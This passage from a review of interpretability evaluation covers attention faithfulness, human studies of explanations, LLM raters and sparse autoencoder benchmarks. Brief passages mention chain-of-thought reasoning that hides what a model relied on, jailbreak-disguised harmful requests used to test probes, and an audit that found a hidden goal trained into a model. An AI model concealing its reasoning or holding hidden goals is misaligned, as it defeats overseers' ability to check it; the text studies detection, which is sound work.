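The argument over attention moved quickly and needed little computing. Jain and Wallace published their code, which let Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduce the experiments quickly. They also revised their paper after Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised it in a blog post. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply took about 250 training runs of 10 minutes to two hours each, nearly all on a single graphics processor.

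Research on attention continued, with different aims. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits the 2019 critique with inspiring several changes to attention, such as training it to concentrate on fewer words. Other researchers began to account for the size of the numbers each weight multiplies, since a large weight on very small numbers contributes little. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why attention needed to be faithful when saliency methods already existed. The original question remained open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observed that both sides had argued mainly from experiments, and took a mathematical approach instead.

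Some newer tests of chain of thought examine the model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as another language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better still. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the model's internal activity into words at each step of the reasoning, and train a classifier to detect from these words when the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Such a classifier needs examples that someone has already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so it cannot show which definition of faithfulness is right.

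Researchers have not agreed on a standard test of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava recommended reporting corruption tests and indirect effects alongside any results from hint-based tests. Three months later, Young's much larger comparison of models used only hint-based tests.

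## Experiments on whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Some researchers test this by giving people explanations and measuring how well they perform a task, usually predicting the model's output, spotting its mistakes, or making a decision with its help. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that few papers include such an experiment.

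### Predicting the model's output

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, noticed that earlier experiments made this too easy. In three of them, participants predicted the output for the same input whose explanation they were reading. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so participants could copy the answer from it. If a model is usually right, participants can also predict its output well by giving the correct answer, even if they know nothing about the model.

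Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the second test, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so knowing the true answer didn't help.

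They tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the model's output, such as the presence of a certain word. Another makes small edits to the input until the output changes, a third points to a similar example that the model has learned, and the last combines the other four. Without explanations, students correctly predicted 63 per cent of the model's outputs for film reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The method based on similar examples raised accuracy on edited inputs by nearly 10 points, with about the same margin. No other method had a clear effect, and none clearly helped with film reviews overall.

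Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons of this kind, enough for one to look positive by chance, as with the dead salmon. They also spread 39 tests over ten combinations of method and dataset, so each estimate depends on a handful of students.

One of their failures shows how a true explanation can be unhelpful. The model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave the presence of that word as the rule for the prediction. The edited review called the film "teary" instead, and the model classified it as negative. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so a student could not use it to predict how the model would classify a review without the word. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion metrics, can disagree for the same reason.

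Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether the student would answer correctly. In the income task, students gave the combined method an average of 5.1, one of the highest ratings, but it raised their accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that participants in this design always see the explanations second, so some of the improvement could come from practice. They therefore assigned each person to a single condition. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and about 240 passed the screening for each of three tasks. The first task used a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such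 as snow. The second used a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, and the third used one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps that highlighted visually striking parts of the image but contained no information about the model. The table gives each group's accuracy relative to the group without maps, so 1.34 means 34 per cent higher accuracy. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how the model's output changes.

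| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

GradCAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions about wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

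Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows where the model's evidence is in an image but not what that evidence is. A map that highlights snow makes the rule obvious, but one that highlights a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model relied on the ear's shape, size or colour. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But they compared only three pairs of classes, and they chose the fox pair because the model often confused the two, so something else about that task might explain why the maps failed there.

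### Spotting mistakes, and whether automatic scores predict benefit

People who rely on a model need to know when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues designed HIVE (2022) partly to test whether explanations help with this. In one task, participants see four predictions for an image, each with its own explanation, and choose the correct one, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did not let them reliably tell right from wrong. Colin and colleagues objected that HIVE simplifies some methods' explanations before showing them to participants. They argue that if an explanation is too complicated to use, the experiment should count that against the method.

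In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues had people classify images with a model's help. Saliency maps were no more effective than similar images from the training data. When distinguishing dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the model did alone. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how well people performed.

Colin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about deletion. Across their tasks, a method's deletion score had little relation to its usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. They inferred that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. But deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, and the six methods also differ in how coarse and noisy their maps are. The result is therefore good evidence that researchers can't use deletion scores to predict which maps will help people, but much weaker evidence about how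 faithfulness affects usefulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had assumed that more correct explanations produce better understanding, without testing this at controlled levels of correctness.

### Making decisions with the model's help

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe two experiments that their group at Carnegie Mellon University ran with outside experts. The first took place at Feedzai, a financial technology company, where professional fraud analysts approved or declined past online purchases. The researchers already knew which purchases were fraudulent. In the control condition, analysts saw the purchase details and a model's risk score. In the other conditions, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method, Tree Interpreter. Analysts did no better with any of the explanations than with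 the score alone.

This result contradicted an earlier fraud-detection study that had found some benefit under more simplified conditions. The researchers had deliberately made the new experiment more like the analysts' normal work. Both studies tested similar explanations on the same kind of task, so together they are fairly good evidence that realism can change the result.

The second experiment was about peer review, in which the organisers of a scientific conference match each submitted paper with a suitable reviewer from a list that a model has narrowed down. The researchers designed a stand-in task with the help of Nihar Shah, an expert on peer review. Participants, who were not real organisers, matched a short summary to one of several articles. Some also saw passages that SHAP or another general method had highlighted. Most of these participants found the highlights helpful, but they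 made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP failed to clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

A method designed for this task did better than both the existing methods and the scores alone. It highlights similar passages in the two texts, so it isn't an explanation of the model. Chen and Talwalkar planned to test it next in more realistic settings. Until someone does, the peer-review result applies only to the stand-in task. The fraud experiment also used a different task, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of using real experts.

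### Control groups and placebos

Suppose loan officers who receive a model's score and an explanation catch more wrongful refusals than officers who work without the model. The improvement might come entirely from the score. Giving both groups the score rules this out, but the officers with explanations might still do better because they spend longer on each case. Giving the other group a placebo explanation of similar length would keep time and attention roughly equal, so any remaining difference would be due to the real explanation's information about the model.

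Colin and colleagues showed one group of participants maps made without the model. If any map made participants study the images more carefully, this group should have done better than the group without maps. It did slightly worse on wolves and foxes and slightly better on leaves, so extra attention can't explain GradCAM's large effect on wolves. The results for leaves also don't fit Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

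In 2020, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter ran a large experiment on decision-making to check common assumptions about interpretability that researchers often stated without testing. Using placebo explanations, they found that feature attributions helped only marginally and in some cases led to worse decisions.

Placebo explanations may affect people's opinions more than their performance. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, cite a small study of a nutrition app in which placebo explanations increased trust about as much as real ones. They argue that almost any coherent explanation will satisfy users more than none. If so, a new method will almost certainly get a good result when researchers compare it with no explanation and ask people how satisfied they are.

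They tested this by teaching about 100 people online to use the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. Participants tried up to ten practice chess puzzles, and a computer assistant recommended the best move after a mistake. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried five test puzzles without help.

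The satisfaction ratings did not support the main argument. The three groups gave similar ratings, and the group without explanations was, if anything, the most satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They treat the similar ratings for placebos and useful explanations as support for their view that users can't tell them apart. But each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

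Performance on the test puzzles depended on the explanation's content. The score, which rewarded solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves, averaged 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after placebos and 0.110 after no explanations. Useful explanations led to statistically significantly higher scores than placebos, but not than no explanations. With only the placebo group as a control, the experiment would have looked like a success. A placebo can itself harm performance, so an experiment also needs a group without explanations to show whether an explanation is better than nothing.

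Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, so their experiment is about how to evaluate explanations rather than any particular explanation method. They discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because participants took too long, made too many mistakes or didn't finish. Excluding poor performances can distort a comparison, although the researchers removed a similar share from each group.

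### The case against requiring people

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people, and described such testing as both necessary and challenging. It can be inexpensive when lay participants are suitable. Colin and colleagues paid each person $1.40 for five to eight minutes, and estimated that testing one more method on one of their tasks would cost $50. Experts are much harder to recruit. Chen and Talwalkar say that taking the fraud analysts away from their normal work created many logistical problems.

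Delay matters more for researchers who are still developing a method. They can run a deletion test on every version, but few would run an experiment with people that often, because they would have to write instructions, get ethical approval, recruit participants and screen out those who don't pay attention.

The results can also be too noisy to guide development. When Hase and Bansal tested LIME on film reviews, they estimated an improvement of 1 percentage point with a margin of error of almost 10, so LIME could have helped a lot or done considerable harm. Detecting a small improvement to LIME would require far more participants.

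Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human approval of an explanation is no evidence that it is faithful to the model. This objection applies fully to satisfaction ratings, and also to some measures of performance. For example, the chess explanations improved people's play without describing how the computer chose its moves. The objection has less force against experiments in which people predict the model's output. Colin and colleagues point out that an explanation that is easy to understand but wrong should lead people to learn the wrong rule and make bad predictions on new inputs. Good predictions are therefore some evidence that the explanation contained true information about the model, provided that the researchers hide the explanation during the test.

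### Simulated users

To reduce the cost, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), by Chen, Talwalkar and others, introduced SimEvals, which replaces the participants with a machine-learning model. For the fraud task, researchers would train this model on purchases, risk scores and explanations, along with the correct decision for each purchase, and then measure its accuracy on new cases. If the model does no better with the explanations than without them, the explanations probably contain little extra information that would help with the decision.

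The researchers compared SimEvals with people on three tasks, including Hase and Bansal's prediction task, to check that it did better with explanations that had helped people than with those that hadn't. Its results also matched the negative results from the fraud analysts. But a model may find patterns that no person would notice, and it would also do very well with the false explanations in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example. Chen and Talwalkar therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

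*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) simulates users whose mental effort can be limited, which makes them engage less with complex explanations. An experiment with real users confirmed this effect. The simulation also accurately predicted which explanations real users would prefer on three tasks, though users may not benefit from the explanations they prefer.

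### Checking whether a task leaves room for improvement

Many experiments find that explanations make little difference, and it is often unclear whether the explanation was bad or the task left no room for it to help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose that researchers do a mathematical analysis before recruiting participants, as Jessica Hullman describes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* They must first define the decision exactly, including the possible actions, the information available and how to score each outcome.

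An experiment is unlikely to reveal much about any explanation method when the details of individual cases can barely improve decisions. Suppose that 90 per cent of a bank's applicants would repay their loans, and loan officers are scored on the share of decisions they get right. An officer who approves everyone scores 90 per cent. If a perfectly rational decision-maker who used everything in each application would score 92 per cent, the details of individual applications can add at most 2 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call this difference the theoretic value of explanation.

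The second check measures how much useful information people's own judgements miss. Suppose that on another group of applicants, approving everyone would score 60 per cent and the ideal decision-maker would score 85 per cent. The researchers ask real officers to predict who will repay, and calculate that a rational decision-maker who saw only those predictions would score 84 per cent. The information in the applications could then add only 1 point to what the officers' judgements already provide, and this gap is called the potential complementary value. If the values from both checks are high, the researchers run a randomised experiment, measure the actual benefit and compare it with the maximum.

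An ideal decision-maker gains nothing from a feature attribution, because it is calculated from an application and a prediction that the decision-maker already has. Explanations can help only people who don't make full use of that information. For the same reason, neither check depends on the explanation, and LIME, SHAP and randomly chosen highlights would all get the same two values. The checks can therefore rule out an uninformative experiment, but they can't replace an experiment or rank the methods. Hullman also accepts that an explanation may be valuable when researchers have scored the wrong thing. For example, a loan officer might learn from it that a refusal was due to unfair treatment and approve the loan, even though the bank's measure of success doesn't include fairness.

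### Language models as raters

The most recent substitute is a rating from a language model. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods on eight qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The qualities included clarity, faithfulness and actionability, which is how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step. The model took the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Across nearly 10,000 evaluations of text-only explanations, no method came first on every quality, and the model gave lower scores for simplicity, clarity and actionability when it played the end user.

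To check these ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of a prediction about whether a customer would leave a telephone company. The correlation between human and model ratings was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But this figure comes from only 32 pairs of average ratings, covering four explanations on eight qualities each. If people and the model both rate explanations higher on clarity than on actionability, the correlation can be high even when their ratings differ on which explanation is best.

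The correlations for individual qualities suggest that this matters. The model ranked the four explanations exactly as people did for simplicity and transparency. For trust calibration, meaning whether an explanation helps people trust the model it explains neither too much nor too little, the correlation was 0.20. For actionability it was −0.89, so the model tended to give its lowest ratings to the explanations people found most helpful for deciding what to do. Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that four explanations are too few for firm conclusions about any single quality. Still, actionability is the quality closest to usefulness, and these results give no reason to trust the model's ratings of it.

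The ratings of faithfulness are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 was given each explanation, the name of the method that produced it and the type of model, but it had no access to the model itself, so it couldn't check whether an explanation was true. For SHAP and LIME, its faithfulness ratings barely correlated with the results of a deletion test (−0.13). The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in these ratings, and SHAP was rated highest. GPT-5.4 may have been rating the methods' reputations, much as some practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study relied on reputation when they chose SHAP over other methods.

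Even if a larger comparison with people showed that the model predicts human ratings accurately, it wouldn't establish that the explanations are useful, because people's ratings are a poor guide to usefulness. In the peer-review experiment, most participants thought the highlights were helpful, but the highlights made their decisions worse. A language model that imitated those participants perfectly would have recommended the highlights too. Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using the model to screen large numbers of explanations and identify those that need a human experiment, rather than to replace people.

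### How well researchers run these experiments

Sokol and Vogt observe that researchers treat user studies as the gold standard but adopted them quickly and without clear guidelines. Many researchers copy questionable procedures from earlier papers, and the results are hard to compare.

In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025), Pičulin, Petek and colleagues examined 607 papers that included user studies. They report that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most also have participants and tasks that differ considerably from those in real use. Pičulin and colleagues call for higher standards, more recognition for good user studies and less reliance on automatic metrics. Standards need to rise first, because researchers might learn very little if they replaced automatic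 metrics with more studies of the current quality.

Sample sizes are another weakness. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022. Of the 206 that had passed peer review, 170 gave no reason for the number of participants. Most papers drew conclusions about people beyond the group they had sampled, and the review found no evidence that quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples. As part of its remedy, authors can simply write that "participants preferred" an explanation instead of claiming that people in general prefer it.

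Publishing incentives may explain why better experiments are rare. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) says that computer science discourages papers that report large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers introduce nothing new. A months-long study showing that LIME doesn't help fraud analysts may be harder to publish than a new variant of LIME with a better deletion score.

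Some researchers changed course because of these experiments. Colin and colleagues concluded that small improvements to saliency maps would not be enough, and called for methods that also show what the model detects in the highlighted regions. Chen and Talwalkar began to favour tools designed for a particular decision over general explanations of a model. Because working with the fraud analysts had been difficult, they first tested their new highlighting method for peer review on a stand-in task with stand-in participants. The method had therefore passed a less realistic test than the one LIME and SHAP had failed.

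## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to improve them

Researchers can test an explanation of a single prediction on the people who wanted it, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of features before anyone has asked a question. This makes it less obvious who should test the SAE or what they should be able to do with it. From 2023, researchers judged new versions of SAEs mainly by automatic scores. In 2025, several teams tried SAEs on practical tasks, and the results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to cut back its work on them.

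### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every word. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many SAE researchers use, each list has 2,304 entries. The entries are hard to interpret individually because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to a popular hypothesis, this happens because the model represents far more concepts than a list has entries. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own pattern across all the entries, and the list is the sum of the patterns for the few concepts present.

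An SAE tries to recover these patterns. If x is the list, the SAE computes

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a list of constants b, and replaces negative results with zero, which is what ReLU means. The result, h, has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, often 16,000 or 65,000 of them, and most entries are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the pattern for one feature. The decoder multiplies each pattern by the feature's strength in h, adds them up with some constants c, and gets x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

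‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Neither term measures whether a feature means anything. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild x from a few patterns is to use the patterns that the model itself uses.

An SAE's loss can be lower when it has a feature that combines two concepts, even if the model represents them separately. Suppose a model represents French text by the pattern (1, 0) and legal text by (0, 1), so a French contract produces (1, 1). An SAE with these two features rebuilds (1, 1) perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Another SAE has an extra feature for French legal text with the pattern (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length as the others. It rebuilds (1, 1) equally well with a single strength of 1.41, so its penalty is only 1.41λ and its loss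 is lower.

### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues showed that SAEs applied to language models could find many features that people could name. Seven new or revised designs followed between April and December 2024. Several differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each word and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of words, so some words can have more active features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Matryoshka SAEs instead change the loss to train several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct x on its own. This encourages the smallest dictionary to learn general features.

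Researchers usually compared designs by their reconstruction error at the same sparsity, meaning the same average number of active features. They measured reconstruction mainly by explained variance and loss recovered. Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the SAE reproduces. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x. If the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 when x is set to zero, and is 2.4 with x̂, the SAE has recovered 95 per cent of the loss.

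These scores can be computed without labels or a judgment about what a feature means. But Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with infinitely many features could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one feature active at a time. Such an SAE would explain nothing, because it would just have a separate feature for every possible x.

### Eight scores instead of one

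SAEBench combines a reconstruction score with seven others. One script runs all eight in one to two hours per SAE.

| Score | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which new texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one or a few features detect a concept, such as positive sentiment |
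| Feature absorption | How often a general feature fails to respond because a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some features alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, but not related facts, such as the language Parisians speak |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some features removes hazardous biological knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
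| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the features for one class damages the detector for that class but not those for other classes |

The sparsity penalty encourages a fault called absorption. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95 per cent of them but miss an arbitrary 5 per cent, because features for those words already encode the first letter. Anyone reading the feature's label would expect it to respond to all words that start with S.

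Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores at the usual levels of sparsity, but reconstructed less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected the Matryoshka SAEs. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, had the worst reconstruction, but a ReLU SAE with an unusually large number of active features had the best result on single-feature probing.

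The rankings also depended on the language model. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR when tested on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, perhaps because it represents professions and similar concepts less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues advised against combining the scores into one, since any weighting would be arbitrary. They also acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks. SAEBench was designed to compare SAEs with one another, so the top-ranked SAE on a task may still be a worse choice than a simpler method.

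### Detecting concepts with and without SAEs

If features correspond to concepts, they should make some practical job easier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probing, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. The ordinary probes were five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on x. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Kantamneni and colleagues expected the SAE probes to help most when training data were scarce or flawed, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

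Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test result will sometimes beat the ordinary probes by luck. To avoid this, the researchers picked the probe that did best on one set of examples and then tested it on another, as an engineer would. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance, which can happen when an extra option sometimes looks best by chance. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when there were few training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, or when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

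One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English texts, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature detected certain English words, although its description mentioned living rooms.

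In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline could produce such a result. SAE probes performed best on 2.2 per cent of datasets when all probes used only the activity at the last word of a text, and on 19.6 per cent when only the SAE probes could use the whole text. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text.

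Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Probing is only one possible use of an SAE, and they call it a proxy too.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test in March 2025. The team had developed JumpReLU and released a large public collection of SAEs, and it wanted to know whether SAEs were useful for any task that people outside interpretability cared about. It chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training).

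The researchers trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous instruction and asks only how many words it contains. They expected SAE probes to work better on the unfamiliar requests, because a few meaningful features should capture the intent of a request rather than superficial differences between datasets.

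Instead, the SAE probes generalized worse than an ordinary linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the entries of x. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. SAE probes using about 20 features did very well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

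The linear probe scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by a useful margin. Smith and colleagues had partly planned for this, and would have counted it as a success if a different kind of method had come close. Their most direct evidence of a fault in the SAEs came from training linear probes on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x. This lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded some of the information the probe needed. But they could not tell whether better SAEs would solve the problem, because harmful intent might be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it.

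Other teams found that SAEs also did badly at steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared SAE steering with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that SAE steering did worse than putting the instruction in the prompt, and worse than a method based on the difference between a model's average activity on texts with and without a concept.

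Their own results, together with the failures elsewhere, led Smith and colleagues to "deprioritise" fundamental research on SAEs, at least for a while, and to suggest that the field had invested too much in them. They said their own results alone would not have been enough to change their direction. They kept SAEs as one of their tools, but advised others to spend much less effort on small gains in reconstruction and to look for the causes of known faults such as absorption.

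### Finding things nobody was looking for

Probing and steering both start with a concept someone has already chosen. A method built for that concept using labelled examples unsurprisingly does better than a general dictionary. Defenders of SAEs reply that the dictionary is most useful when nobody knows what to look for.

Smith and colleagues found that, in an early version of their data, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such clues before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human- and AI-written texts. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a feature that responded to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of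 0.82.

These discoveries were useful, but they may not have required an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe on 2.8 million words and word fragments from a general text collection. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the same flaw. SAEs do have the advantage of splitting a difference between two datasets into several features that a researcher can inspect separately, whereas an ordinary probe gives only one combined score. Public websites also describe many SAE features already.

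Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, gives examples involving models rather than datasets. SAEs revealed that a language model represents whether it can recall facts about a given person or place. They also helped researchers find a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The second case was a blind test, but it was made easier because the researchers also had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind concludes that SAEs are powerful for this kind of exploration, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it instead. A fair test of this view would give two teams the same model, provide one team with an SAE and the other with simpler tools, and count what each team found.

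### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether a good score showed that an SAE had learned anything about the model. They first used artificial data whose true features they knew, making each data point by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random patterns with 100 entries each. They then trained four SAE designs on this data with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

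Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct data well even when almost all their features are wrong. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the planted patterns, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. When all patterns were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 patterns despite explaining about two thirds of the variance.

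The percentages depend on the data built by the researchers, who packed a very large number of patterns into a very small space. In the smaller experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, an SAE recovered nearly all the planted features at one setting. TopK's success did not carry over to real models, where TopK was as close to its random baselines as the other designs were.

Those baselines are versions of an SAE in which one part keeps its random starting values or stays close to them. In the first, the decoder's patterns stay random while the rest of the SAE trains. In the second, the decoder can change, but each pattern must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the third, the encoder's matrix stays random. The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B.

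| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These figures use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline did this well on all three. Across several models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, though the gaps are small for a method that is supposed to find a model's concepts.

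The baselines are also less random than they sound, and the second leaves considerable room for learning. A pattern with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random patterns with 2,304 entries typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of matching a given concept's pattern closely, but it could learn a good approximation. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to other directions, the probing score fell slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. The scores therefore don't depend much on this room for learning, which supports their argument.

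The first baseline has a different problem. It has a random decoder but a trained encoder, so it could do well on probing and automated interpretability even if those scores measured the encoder perfectly. Both scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that each feature had another feature's pattern, both scores stayed the same. The RAVEL score, which does depend on the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

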